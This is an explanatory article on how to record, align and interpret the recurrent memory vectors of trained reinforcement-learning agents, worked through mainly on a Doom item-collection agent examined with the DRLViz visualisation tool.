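# Interpreting a trained reinforcement learning agent's memory over a long episode

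## Recurrent agents and what their memory vectors hold

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated building. At each step, it receives an observation (often a camera image) and takes an action, and the environment returns a reward, a number that is high when things go as the designer wants. An episode is one run from reset to success, death or timeout. Training adjusts the agent's weights until its actions produce high reward. After that, the weights no longer change.

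Two quantities matter throughout an episode. The policy is the agent's rule for giving each available action a probability. The value is its estimate of the reward still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V_t = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots\right]$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a reward of 0.5 received 100 steps ahead adds only about 0.18 to the current value. Many agents compute policy and value from the same internal numbers. In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) trained maze agents with one linear layer for policy and another for value, both on top of a shared network. A pattern in those shared numbers may therefore help the agent choose actions, predict reward, or both.

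### Why an agent needs memory

An agent in a maze often can't choose a good move from its current image alone, as a chess program can from the current board, because the image doesn't show the room behind the agent or the dead end it visited a minute ago. Researchers call such a setting partially observable, because each observation shows only part of the environment's true state, and two different states can produce the same image.

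The T-maze is about the simplest test of an agent's memory. A cue at the start of a corridor indicates left or right, then disappears, and the agent has to turn that way at the far end. In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) used corridors of fixed length. An agent without memory succeeded half the time, which is chance, and an agent with a recurrent network succeeded every time.

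A task can demand less memory than it seems to, though. In Mirowski and colleagues' 3D mazes, a single view was often ambiguous, yet a memoryless agent did competitively as long as the goal never moved, perhaps because fixed weights can store a decent route or a wall-following habit. In another maze, where the goal was hidden in one of four alcoves and the alcove varied between episodes, the recurrent agents averaged 244 points and the memoryless ones 98. The best recurrent agent took 15.3 seconds to find the goal the first time and 3.2 seconds on later trips in the same episode, while the best memoryless agent took 9.3 seconds and then 9.0.

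### How the memory vector changes

A recurrent agent carries its past in a list of numbers of fixed length, the memory vector $h_t$ (most papers call it the hidden state). One function, with the same weights at every step, combines the previous vector with the new observation:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The policy computes the next action from the memory vector $h_t$. Anything that happened before the current observation can affect that action only through $h_{t-1}$, which is why the vector is worth interpreting. A unit is a single coordinate of the vector, followed through time.

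The function $f$ is often a gated recurrent unit, or GRU, which despite its name is a whole layer of units. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, write it in this form, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1 and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry:

$$r_t = \sigma(W_r o_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r)$$

$$z_t = \sigma(W_z o_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z)$$

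$$\tilde h_t = \tanh(W o_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b)$$

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t$$

The $W$, $U$ and $b$ terms are weights. The candidate $\tilde h_t$ is the proposed new value for each unit. The reset gate $r_t$ sets how much of the old memory enters that proposal, and the update gate $z_t$ sets how much of the proposal replaces the old value. Since $\tanh$ stays between −1 and 1, a unit that starts at zero stays in that range.

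Take one unit that stands at −0.80. At the first step nothing relevant is in view, the sum inside the update gate comes to −4, and so $z = \sigma(-4) = 0.018$. The candidate happens to be 0.50. The new value is

$$0.982 \times (-0.80) + 0.018 \times 0.50 = -0.78$$

and the unit has held its content almost unchanged. At the second step an item comes into view, the sum inside the gate jumps to 3, and $z = \sigma(3) = 0.953$. With a candidate of 0.90, the unit moves to

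$$0.047 \times (-0.78) + 0.953 \times 0.90 = 0.82$$

One step has overwritten the old value and flipped its sign.

Holding of this kind leaks. If the gate stays at 0.018, each step multiplies the old value by 0.982, and after 100 steps about 16% of it is left. To keep half of a value for 525 steps by the gate alone, $z$ would have to sit near 0.0013. But a unit can also hold a value by regenerating it, because the candidate itself depends on the old memory. Wang and colleagues construct a unit with its gate fixed at one half:

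$$w_t = \tfrac{1}{2} w_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(2 w_{t-1})$$

If the memory value starts at about 0.96, it stays there forever, even though the update replaces half of it at every step. A half-open gate therefore doesn't prove that the agent is forgetting what it stored.

Software implementations also differ on whether a gate value near 1 keeps the old value or overwrites it. The documentation of PyTorch's *GRU*, a standard building block for such agents, gives $h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde h_t + z_t \odot h_{t-1}$. Under this convention, a $z$ near 1 keeps the old value, and the two gates in the example would be 0.982 and 0.047. Someone who records gates under one convention and interprets them under the other will mistake every held value for an overwritten one.

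### Agents with two vectors, or with none

The main alternative to the GRU is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which carries two vectors from step to step. In the version that Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, describe, a cell state $c_t$ does the storing and a hidden state $h_t$ is what the rest of the network receives:

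$$c_t = g^{\text{forget}}_t \odot c_{t-1} + g^{\text{input}}_t \odot \tilde c_t, \qquad h_t = g^{\text{output}}_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

An LSTM has separate gates for forgetting and writing, whereas a GRU controls both through $z_t$. The LSTM's output gate matters more for interpretation. A cell value of 2.0 behind an output gate of 0.02 appears in the hidden state as 0.02, so a unit can look inactive while its cell stores information that will appear in the hidden state 200 steps later. A GRU has no output gate and exposes its whole memory at every step. For an LSTM, "the memory vector" therefore has to mean the hidden state and the cell state together.

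Some agents have no single memory vector. Transformer agents use attention, a learned weighting over stored representations of earlier steps, and others write to and read from external memory slots. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists recurrent networks and transformers as the most widely used memories in this field, but describes transformers' impact as more modest. Results depend heavily on the task. Shchendrigin and colleagues chained ten T-maze corridors of random length, up to five steps each, so that every new cue cancelled the last. The LSTM agent completed all of its runs and the transformer agent completed none. On a simple grid task with one coloured cube, the transformer agent always succeeded, while the LSTM agent succeeded 52% of the time.

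### A Doom agent with 128 units

*DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) presents a tool for viewing the memory of a small agent that plays scenarios built on the video game Doom. The agent receives only pixels, with no coordinates or list of what it has collected. Each 112 by 64 pixel colour image passes through three convolutional layers, which pick out local visual patterns, and then a layer that outputs a feature vector. This vector takes the place of $o_t$ in a GRU with 128 units. A final layer maps the GRU's 128 numbers to probabilities for five actions: forward, left, right, forward-left and forward-right. During training the agent sometimes takes less probable actions to explore, but once trained it always takes the most probable one.

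Its main task comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning on a Budget* (Beeching, Wolf and colleagues, 2019), which presents a set of scenarios designed to require an agent to explore and store information. The agent must collect four items in a fixed order: a green armour, a red armour, a health pack and a blue soul-sphere. Walls, items and starting position change at random between episodes. Each correct item adds 0.5 to the reward. A wrong one subtracts 0.25 and kills the agent immediately, and every step subtracts 0.0001. The episode times out after 525 steps, which matches Beeching and colleagues' limit of 2,100 game steps, with the agent making one decision every four game steps.

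The agent's view covers 90 degrees, so at any moment it cannot see three quarters of its surroundings. To do well, it needs some record of how many items it has collected, because collecting the soul-sphere is worth 0.5 at the end but is fatal before that. A record of where it passed the later items would save time, though it could search for them again instead. Longer sequences are much harder. In Beeching and colleagues' tests on unseen layouts, the average return scaled by the number of items fell from 0.86 with four items to 0.08 with eight.

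In a second task, health gathering, the agent must keep picking up health packs to survive while avoiding poison. Jaunet and colleagues used a larger memory of 512 units for this task. A unit that follows health would be much less surprising here than in the item task, because health determines how long the episode lasts. In the item task, a wrong pick-up kills the agent at any health level.

### Belief, and the part of it worth keeping

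There is a standard answer to what an ideal memory would contain. The belief is the probability distribution over the true state of the environment, given everything observed and done so far. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, set out how it changes after an action $a$ and a new observation $o'$. For an environment with a finite number of states, the rule is

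$$b'(s') \propto O(o' \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

The sum predicts the next state from the old belief $b$ and $T$, the probability that the action leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. Multiplying by $O$ then gives more weight to states in which the new observation was likely.

Suppose the soul-sphere is equally likely to be in room A or room B. The agent looks into room A and sees no sphere, but one corner is out of sight, so it would miss a sphere in A 20% of the time. Multiplying each room's prior probability by the chance of seeing no sphere if it were there gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for A and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for B. After rescaling, the belief is 17% for A and 83% for B.

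An agent that stores only its belief can still act optimally, because two histories that lead to the same belief have the same best action and the same expected reward. The belief update also has the same form as the recurrent one, since both compute a new summary from the old summary and a new observation. This is a reason to expect belief-like content in a trained memory, and Lambrechts and colleagues found that the memory and the belief grew more alike during training.

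But an agent needs far less than a full belief. In Doom, a full belief would cover every wall texture and every possible arrangement of unseen rooms. If two beliefs differ only in the texture of a distant wall, and no future reward depends on that texture, the best action is the same under both now and later, so one memory vector can represent both. A good memory can therefore drop everything in the belief that makes no difference to action. Trained memories do not necessarily do this cleanly. In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tested agents in games where the current screen contained everything relevant, and found that value estimates still responded to observations from much earlier in the episode.

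### Tracks, decodable, used

Finding information in a memory vector therefore doesn't show whether or how the agent uses it. Three claims about a task variable, each stronger than the last, are easy to confuse. A task variable is a quantity from the simulator's log, such as health, reward or whether an item is in view.

A unit *tracks* a variable if the two rise and fall together, which can be true within a single episode. The variable is *decodable* if a small model trained afterwards, called a decoder or probe, can predict it from the memory vector in episodes not used to fit the decoder. The decoder can combine many units, so no single unit has to carry the variable. The information is *used* if altering it in the memory would change what the agent does.

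The half-open unit $w$ from earlier shows how the first two can hold without the third. Wang and colleagues pair it with a second unit, $v$, which averages recent inputs, and with an output layer that reads only $v$. Unit $w$ receives no input, so it stays at 0.96 if it starts there, and by symmetry it also stays at −0.96. Suppose an experimenter starts $w$ at 0.96 whenever an episode opens in the north room and at −0.96 whenever it opens in the south room. The unit then tracks the starting room perfectly, and a decoder that checks only the sign of $w$ will identify the room correctly at every step of every new episode. But changing $w$ would not alter any action, because $w$ feeds neither the output layer nor $v$.

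That case is artificial, but recurrent networks can carry information even when training hasn't taught them to. In the same paper, some agents kept their recurrent weights at their random starting values while the layers around them learned. These agents still reported a one-bit cue after 128 steps with 100% success, matching agents with fully trained GRUs. The trained layers did use the cue in that task. But if random weights can carry one bit that far, a decoder that recovers an old observation from a memory vector may be picking up a by-product of the architecture.

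Agents also differ in how much they rely on their memory as a whole. *MemJev* (2026) reports that one agent's success rate fell from 57.3% to 26.8% when experimenters cleared its recurrent visual memory before each decision and rebuilt it from the last eight frames. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), fixing both LSTM vectors at their average values had a significant effect on robot-arm agents trained with randomised visuals, but only a slight effect on some agents trained without them.

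Whether an agent uses the information in its memory may also depend on the size of its environment. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained GRU agents to forage for food and water, some with an extra objective of predicting their own position. Agents trained without that objective performed worse in large arenas but not in small ones. Because the comparison is between separately trained agents, it is only indirect evidence about use, but it suggests that a position signal the agent needs in a large arena may go almost unused in a small one.

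## Recording an episode and aligning it with decisions, rewards and health

To relate a memory vector to health or reward, a researcher runs the trained agent again with its weights frozen. At every step, the researcher saves the agent's observation, memory vector, action probabilities, chosen action and value estimate, along with the reward, health, position and events such as pick-ups from the simulator. The simulator data can include facts that the agent never receives.

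Jaunet and colleagues ran their Doom agent 20 times, with new item positions and a new starting point each time. With 128 units and at most 525 steps per episode, the memory record has at most

$$20 \times 525 \times 128 = 1{,}344{,}000$$

numbers, or about 5 megabytes at four bytes each. Their files averaged about 30 megabytes per episode, so the memory vectors are a small part of the cost, and there is little reason to save only some units or every tenth step. Longer tasks need more room. In ForageWorld, the foraging simulation of Simmons-Edler and colleagues, an agent with 512 units that survived to the limit of 100,000 steps would produce 51 million numbers in one episode, though even good agents usually die earlier.

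It's hard to know in advance which task variables will matter. Simmons-Edler and colleagues saved more than 30 entries per step, including the timers that determine when the agent next loses a point of food or water. They still couldn't log the exact locations of all trees, rocks and lakes, which limited what they could learn about navigation by landmarks.

The best safeguard against forgetting to record a variable is being able to rerun the episode and add it later. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that saves the random seeds, environment settings and software versions along with the data. The same policy then regenerates the same episodes, provided its own random choices are seeded too. But Minari's recorder wraps the environment, and the memory vector $h_t$ is inside the agent, so it needs its own logging code. Feeding the saved observations back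 through the frozen agent also recovers $h_t$, but only if the saved images are exact. Minari can compress frames as JPEGs, and the resulting errors would carry over from one recomputed memory vector to the next.

### Which memory vector belongs to which reward

Step $t$ consists of observation $o_t$, memory vector $h_t$, action $a_t$ and reward $r_t$, in that order. The reward arrives with the next observation, $o_{t+1}$. *RLDS* (Ramos and Hussenot, 2021) defines a step in the same way, as an observation, the action applied to it and the resulting reward. It warns that slight differences between formats can cause bugs that are very hard to find.

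Suppose the Doom agent has the green armour and walks into the red one during step 200:

| Step $t$ | Visible in $o_t$ | Action from $h_t$ | Reward $r_t$ | Items held before the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 199 | red armour, near | forward | −0.0001 | 1 |
| 200 | red armour, very near | forward | 0.4999 | 1 |
| 201 | no armour | left | −0.0001 | 2 |

The pick-up first affects the image at step 201, so $h_{201}$ is the first memory vector that can reflect it. If the logging code updates the memory before saving the row, it records $h_{201}$ beside the reward of step 200. A unit that only registers the pick-up then looks like part of the decision that earned the reward. It is just as easy to make the opposite error by reading the item count after the action, which puts a 2 in row 200 and makes the same unit look one step late.

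A shift of one step barely matters for a variable that changes slowly, like health, but it matters a great deal when you need to know whether a unit changed before or after an event.

Mismatched array lengths are a common cause of such shifts. In the Minari format described in the Farama Foundation's *Dataset Standards*, an episode has one more observation than actions, because the last action also produces an observation. Trimming the wrong end of the observation list shifts every observation by one step.

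The files for the Doom study are also easy to misread. Jaunet and colleagues store the score as a running total, so the reward for a step is the difference between two neighbouring entries. They store each action as a number, but their documentation lists eight actions and the agent in the study had only five. The file should therefore include the action names with the data.

ViZDoom, the library that connects agents to Doom, returns no state once an episode has finished, according to the Farama Foundation's *DoomGame* documentation. The item task ends as soon as the agent takes a wrong item or the final soul-sphere, so the agent never computes a memory vector after either event. Its memory will therefore have no unit that represents "all four items collected".

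### Frame skip, greedy actions and resets

ViZDoom repeats each of the Doom agent's actions for four game steps (tics) and returns a single reward for them. At Doom's normal 35 tics per second, one row of the log covers 0.11 seconds and a full 525-row episode lasts a minute. The log doesn't separate events within a row, so if acid removes 10 points of the agent's health and a health pack restores 10 during the same four tics, the logged health doesn't change.

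This frame skip has to match the one used in training. The standard wrapper described on the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Env* page defaults to one tic per action. An agent trained at four tics per action but recorded at one would update its memory four times as often per second of play, so a unit that loses 2% of its content at each update would decay about four times too fast in game time.

How the agent picks its actions also affects the data. The trained Doom agent is greedy, meaning it always takes the most probable action. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) also evaluated their agents with a deterministic policy in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*. If the game has no unseeded randomness, a greedy agent run 20 times from one seed produces the same episode 20 times, so each episode needs its own seed. An agent that samples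 from its action probabilities produces more varied episodes, and the log must then include both the probabilities and the action drawn.

*Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that data for analysing a recurrent agent must consist of coherent trajectories that the agent could experience, and that these should cover the range of possible situations. A skilled greedy agent may almost never drop to low health, which leaves few rows that show how its memory responds. Sampling actions can add more of these cases, but it also leads to states that the greedy agent would never reach. It is probably safer to record the agent in the mode in which people will use it and to keep sampled runs as a separate dataset.

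The memory vector normally resets to its starting value when a new episode begins, but *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes agents that keep their memory across several episodes of one task so they can adapt to it. The log should therefore mark memory resets separately from environment resets.

Running many environments in parallel adds a further complication, which *Deep Dive* (Towers, 2025) explains for Gymnasium, a widely used interface between agents and environments. In "next-step" mode, the call after a death only resets the environment, so that row isn't a real step and the researcher should drop it. In "same-step" mode, the call that ends an episode returns the new episode's first observation and puts the old episode's last observation in a separate field. Unless the recording code accounts for this, the new episode's first image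 updates the dead agent's memory. Running one environment at a time is simpler for a few dozen episodes.

The log should also record why an episode ended. Younis and colleagues distinguish termination, such as death or success, from truncation by a time limit. A high value estimate one step before death is a bad mistake, but the same estimate one step before a timeout may be reasonable, because an agent that receives only pixels may have no way to tell that time is nearly up.

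Twenty episodes are enough to examine a memory and form hypotheses, but few for testing those hypotheses. The agent can collect the red armour only once per episode, so 20 episodes contain at most 20 pick-ups, however many rows the log has. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) fitted decoders to a drone agent's memory on episodes from 250 seeds and tested them on 250 others. The memory vectors from 500 Doom episodes would take up only about 134 megabytes.

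### Variables computed from the log

Jaunet and colleagues display six series beneath the memory. One is the agent's health, from 0 to 100. Another marks each step at which the agent gathers an item, and a third is 1 when an item is in view and 0 otherwise. The orientation series gives the angle to the item, from −45 to 45 degrees, which matches the agent's 90-degree view. The other two measure how much the agent turns and how undecided it is.

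Small choices in computing these series can create false patterns. When no item is in view, the angle has no value, and filling the gap with 0 would falsely indicate an item straight ahead. The simulator's records determine whether an item counts as in view, so an item may count even when it covers only a few pixels at the far end of a hall.

Jaunet and colleagues call the turning series variation. It measures how the agent's heading changes over three consecutive steps. Headings wrap around at 360 degrees, so a turn from 359 to 1 degree is 2 degrees, not 358. The researchers read high values as hesitation or turning around, and low values as a sign that the agent is moving toward its target. But they note that an agent stuck against a wall may choose turns that have no effect, which also keeps variation low.

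The last series is decision ambiguity, which they define as one minus the variance of the action probabilities. They give its range as 0 for sure to 1 for unsure, on the grounds that probabilities add up to 1 and their variance therefore lies between 0 and 1. That's true, but the variance never gets anywhere near 1. With five actions the mean probability is always 0.2, and the variance is largest when one action has all the probability:

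$$V_{\max} = \frac{(1-0.2)^2 + 4\,(0-0.2)^2}{5} = \frac{0.64 + 0.16}{5} = 0.16$$

Ambiguity therefore never falls below 0.84, even when the agent is completely certain. On a chart from 0 to 1, the whole series sits in the top sixth, so the agent always looks unsure.

Dividing the variance by 0.16 before subtracting it from 1 repairs the range. A common alternative is normalised entropy, which is also 0 for a certain agent and 1 for equal probabilities:

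$$H = -\frac{\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}{\ln 5}$$

| Action probabilities | 1 − variance | Rescaled | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.968 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.960 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.840 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The two middle rows swap order depending on the measure. By variance, an agent split between two actions is less sure than one with a clear favourite and four unlikely alternatives, but by entropy it is more sure. A claim that a unit tracks the agent's indecision could therefore depend on which measure is used.

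Neither number measures the agent's uncertainty about the world. In a dead end, turning left and turning right may be equally good, and an agent that has correctly recognised the dead end will still split its probabilities between them. Two of the five Doom actions are left and forward-left, so an even split between those two shows little uncertainty about which way to go.

### Health, time and reward in two environments

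Some task variables are correlated by the design of the task. In the standard version of Doom's health gathering task, described on the Farama Foundation's *Default scenarios/environments* page, an acid floor periodically hurts the agent and medkits restore part of its health. The agent receives +1 for every tic it stays alive and −100 for dying. Between medkits, health falls over time. Until death, the running score equals the number of tics survived, so a unit that follows the score is indistinguishable from one that counts time.

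Health may also be on the screen. ViZDoom leaves out the status display by default, but it flashes the screen when the agent takes damage or picks something up. The full display is on in the environments based on Doom's original levels, according to the Farama Foundation's *Playing original Doom levels* page. A unit that tracks health there may only be reflecting the number in the current image. With the display off, the agent can at best estimate its health from the flashes and from how long it has walked on acid. ViZDoom can also tie reward directly to health, through optional settings that reward health gained or penalize damage.

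ForageWorld ties them together by design. The agent lives on a 96 by 96 grid, of which it sees a 9 by 11 patch around itself. It eats cows, which wander away from fixed spawn points and run out locally, and drinks from lakes. Predators appear near the food and give chase when they have a clear view of the agent. Hunger and thirst eventually reduce health, and the agent dies when health reaches zero. Sleep restores energy and sometimes health, but it leaves the agent unable to move. Simmons-Edler and colleagues define the reward at each step as

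$$R = 0.1 \times \left[1 + \operatorname{sgn}(\text{health}-5) + \operatorname{sgn}(\text{food}-5) + \operatorname{sgn}(\text{drink}-5) + \operatorname{sgn}(\text{energy}-5)\right]$$

where sgn is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. Take an agent with health 8, food 7, drink 6 and energy 9. All four signs are +1, and the reward is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Now let food fall to 3 and energy to 4. Two signs turn negative, and the reward is 0.1 × (1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1) = 0.1. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that the reward is positive only when all four resources are above the threshold, but by their own formula it stays positive with two of them below it.

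The formula makes units harder to interpret. The reward doesn't change when health drops from 9 to 6, but it falls by 0.2 when health drops from 6 to 4, the same amount as if the agent had become thirsty instead. A unit that signals "health above half" would match the health term of the reward perfectly. Prolonged hunger lowers health, so the food term and health tend to fall together, and reward would be correlated with health even if the formula left health out. The observation also contains all four levels, so a unit could follow any of them without storing anything.

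One check needs no memory vectors at all. The variance inflation factor measures how well the other variables predict a given one:

$$\text{VIF} = \frac{1}{1-R^2}$$

Here $R^2$ is the share of the variable's variance that the others explain. Simmons-Edler and colleagues computed the variance inflation factor for seven variables that they used to predict which food patch an agent would revisit, and every value was below 10. A limit of 10 is lenient, because at that value the other variables explain 90% of the variance. Running the same check on health, elapsed time and reward would show early on whether we can separate them at all in a given log.

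### Separating health from time

If two variables are too closely linked in the log to separate, the researcher can often change the simulator and record a new log in which they vary more independently. The simplest change is to randomise the starting health. Suppose the agent loses one point every five steps and finds no medkits for the first 100 steps. When every episode starts at 100, health and elapsed time have a correlation of −1. When starting health varies evenly between 40 and 100, the correlation across many episodes weakens to about −0.32.

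Within each episode, however, health still falls at a constant rate, so varying the starting health helps only with comparisons between episodes. The effect also fades, because an agent that keeps finding medkits will end up near full health whatever level it started at. Random damage, on a schedule drawn before the episode begins, breaks the link between health and time within an episode as well. A researcher can program either change in the scenario's script, and ViZDoom also accepts console commands during play. The values should stay within the range the agent encountered in training, or the log will show how its memory behaves in situations it never learned to handle.

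For the Doom agent, these changes also test what a supposed health unit follows. The agent receives only pixels, with no status display, so the first image does not depend on starting health. A unit that followed health would have to differ between episodes that start at 40 and at 100, but the agent has no information that would let the unit do so. If the unit traces the same curve in both, it is following elapsed time or damage taken since the start.

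A researcher can check the analysis by turning off the screen flashes and removing health at random moments. If nothing else in the image reveals the damage, no unit can respond until the damage has a visible effect. An analysis that finds an immediate response has a fault, most likely a misaligned log.

If a frozen agent doesn't receive the reward as an input, changing the reward during recording won't change its behavior, and its memory will still reflect the reward it trained on. To separate health from reward in what the agent has learned, the researcher has to train another agent with a different reward.

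## Reading the memory as a picture over time

A full-length Doom episode produces 67,200 memory values. Before Jaunet and colleagues built their tool, DRLViz, they watched how researchers coped with this much data. The researchers replayed videos of the agent. Sometimes they also printed the network's internal values whenever an item was in view and searched the printout by eye for unusual numbers. DRLViz puts the video, the memory and the task variables on one screen and lets the user move through them together.

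### The memory timeline

The centre of the screen is a heat map. Each memory vector is a column of 128 coloured cells, one per unit, and the columns run from left to right in time order until the end of the episode. Each row therefore shows one unit over time. Negative values are blue and positive values are orange, with darker colours for values further from zero and grey for values near zero. A unit that holds −0.78 for 200 steps and then jumps to 0.82 appears as a long dark blue stripe that turns dark orange from one column to the next.

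Charts below the heat map show the task variables from the log and the action probabilities on the same time axis. A slider moves through all of them at once and updates the camera image and a map of the agent's path. The user can drag a task variable up to overlay it on the heat map. If a row is orange whenever a health pack is in view and grey the rest of the time, the two may be related.

The user then selects an interval on the timeline, or draws a box on the map to select every step the agent spent in one place. In an example from Jaunet and colleagues, more units were active while the agent faced health packs than while it faced a dead end, and they suggest that the extra units perhaps encode information about health packs. That's possible, but an agent facing a health pack is usually also walking forward with open floor ahead, and the extra units could encode either of those instead.

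Beyond about 1,200 steps or 1,000 units, each cell in the picture becomes smaller than a pixel. If a 100,000-step ForageWorld episode were squeezed into 1,200 columns, each column would average about 83 steps, and a unit that flipped between −0.8 and 0.8 in that time would look grey. The user would have to zoom in to see the flips, and would need to know where to look.

### Four rules for ordering the rows

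The rows start in the order in which the network happens to store its units, which has no meaning. DRLViz can sort them by four rules, so that the units most likely to be interesting come to the top. With $h_{t,i}$ for the value of unit $i$ at step $t$, and $n$ for the number of steps, the first three are

$$\text{activation}_i = \sum_{t=1}^{n} |h_{t,i}|$$

$$\text{change}_i = \sum_{t=1}^{n-1} |h_{t,i} - h_{t+1,i}|$$

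$$\text{stable}_i = \frac{1}{\text{change}_i}$$

The fourth rule, similar, needs a selected interval $I$. Jaunet and colleagues describe it as finding units whose average inside the interval differs from their average outside it:

$$\text{similar}_i = \left|\,\operatorname{mean}_{t \in I} h_{t,i} - \operatorname{mean}_{t \notin I} h_{t,i}\,\right|$$

Their printed formula differs slightly because its sums stop one step early and it uses two different labels for the unit. Elsewhere they say the rule finds units that stay constant during the interval, which is a different property.

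Take three invented units over six steps, with steps 4 to 6 as the selected interval:

| Unit | Values at steps 1 to 6 | Activation | Change | Stable | Similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 | **5.1** | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 3.0 | **4.0** | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 | **2.5** | **0.40** |

Ranking by activation puts unit A first, ranking by change puts B first, and the other two rules put C first. C behaves like a switch that turns on at step 4, but the activation rule ranks it last. DRLViz describes the activation rule as finding the units "most involved in decisions", but A has almost the same value at every step, so it can hardly explain why the agent turned left at one moment and right at another.

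The stable rule is good at finding switches because a switch changes only once, but it picks out dead units just as well. A unit stuck at zero has a change of 0, so its stable score is infinite and it ranks above C.

The user can apply the rules to the whole episode or only to the selected interval. The choice matters because C, for example, doesn't change within steps 4 to 6. DRLViz keeps the chosen order when the user opens another episode, so they can follow one row across episodes.

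### A map of memory vectors

DRLViz also draws each memory vector as a dot on a flat map, so that similar vectors lie close together. The method is t-SNE, which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2008. It first turns distances between the 128-number vectors into neighbour probabilities:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\left(-\lVert h_i - h_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

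The width $\sigma_i$ adapts to each point so that every vector has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, often about 30. The method averages the probabilities for the two directions of each pair, then moves the dots $y_i$ around the map until a second set of probabilities, $q_{ij} \propto (1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}$, matches the averaged set as closely as possible. It penalises separating two close neighbours much more heavily than placing two distant vectors near each other. As a result, t-SNE preserves local neighbourhoods, as *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, but the distance between two clusters on the map means little.

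A user can draw a loop around a cluster of dots, and DRLViz selects the matching steps on the timeline. An agent's memory changes gradually, so the vectors closest to the one from step 200 will usually be those from steps 199 and 201, whatever the memory contains. A cluster may therefore show only that its steps were close in time, rather than a situation that the agent recognises or a goal that it pursues.

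Suppose every unit drifts at random, with no connection to the game, and has a correlation of 0.98 between its values at neighbouring steps. The expected squared distance between two memory vectors $k$ steps apart, as a share of that between two unrelated vectors, is then $1 - 0.98^k$. This is 2% for one step, 18% for ten steps and 87% for a hundred. With about 30 effective neighbours, most of a vector's neighbours would come from the 15 steps on either side of it. The map would show strings of consecutive steps and could break them into pieces wherever the drift happened to be fast.

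A gap between two clusters shows that the memory changed quickly at that point. To learn whether the clusters mean anything more, a researcher needs to plot many episodes on one map. Suppose the agent finds the green armour at step 40 in one episode and at step 200 in another. If the second episode's vector from step 100 lies among vectors from other searches for the green armour, the map supports the idea of a "searching for the first item" state. If it lies among vectors from step 100 of other episodes, elapsed time is the better explanation. The first few steps aren't useful for this comparison because every episode starts from the same memory vector.

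*VISITOR* (Metz, Bykovets and colleagues, 2023) puts all episodes on a shared map, using a related method called UMAP. The tool proposes clusters for the user to label, using an algorithm that considers time as well as position on the map. This makes connected stretches of play easy to see, but by design it also makes the algorithm more likely to group steps that are close in time.

### Three experts, 35 minutes each

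Jaunet and colleagues tested DRLViz with three experienced reinforcement learning researchers from two academic laboratories. Each watched a 10-minute demonstration on the health gathering task and then explored recordings of the four-item agent for 35 minutes, thinking aloud. Each session ended with a questionnaire and a discussion, and took about an hour. One of the researchers, Expert 1, had designed both the agent and its task and was the main collaborator on DRLViz.

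Expert 1 selected the last part of an episode, from one step after the agent collected the health pack (the third item) until it collected the soul-sphere. He sorted the rows by change and noticed two units that were blue throughout this interval and grey for the rest of the episode. He called them flags, meaning units that store a yes or no, and concluded that they may represent "the health pack is collected, so look for the soul-sphere".

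The two units became active four steps before the pick-up, or nearly half a second of play, which is too early for a one-step logging error to explain. A unit that records the pick-up can't change before it happens. These two might instead respond to a health pack at close range, or to the approach to any item the agent is about to take. The health pack is also the third of four items, so the period after it is the last part of the episode, and we can't distinguish "health pack collected" from "late in the episode" using one episode.

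The same expert noticed on the action chart that the agent had repeated one action for almost 15 steps. The replay showed the agent in a dead end, turning right until it faced back the way it had come. In a second stretch of repeated actions, the agent was escaping from the same dead end. He concluded that the agent had wandered back in while searching for items because its memory did not encode the dead end.

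The agent's return to the dead end is evidence about its behaviour, but weaker evidence about its memory. The agent may have stored the dead end without using that information, or stored something too vague to keep it from returning. A decoder trained to predict whether the agent has already visited the place in front of it could help tell these cases apart. Expert 1 also suggested that a well-trained agent meets few dead ends and may therefore forget how to escape them.

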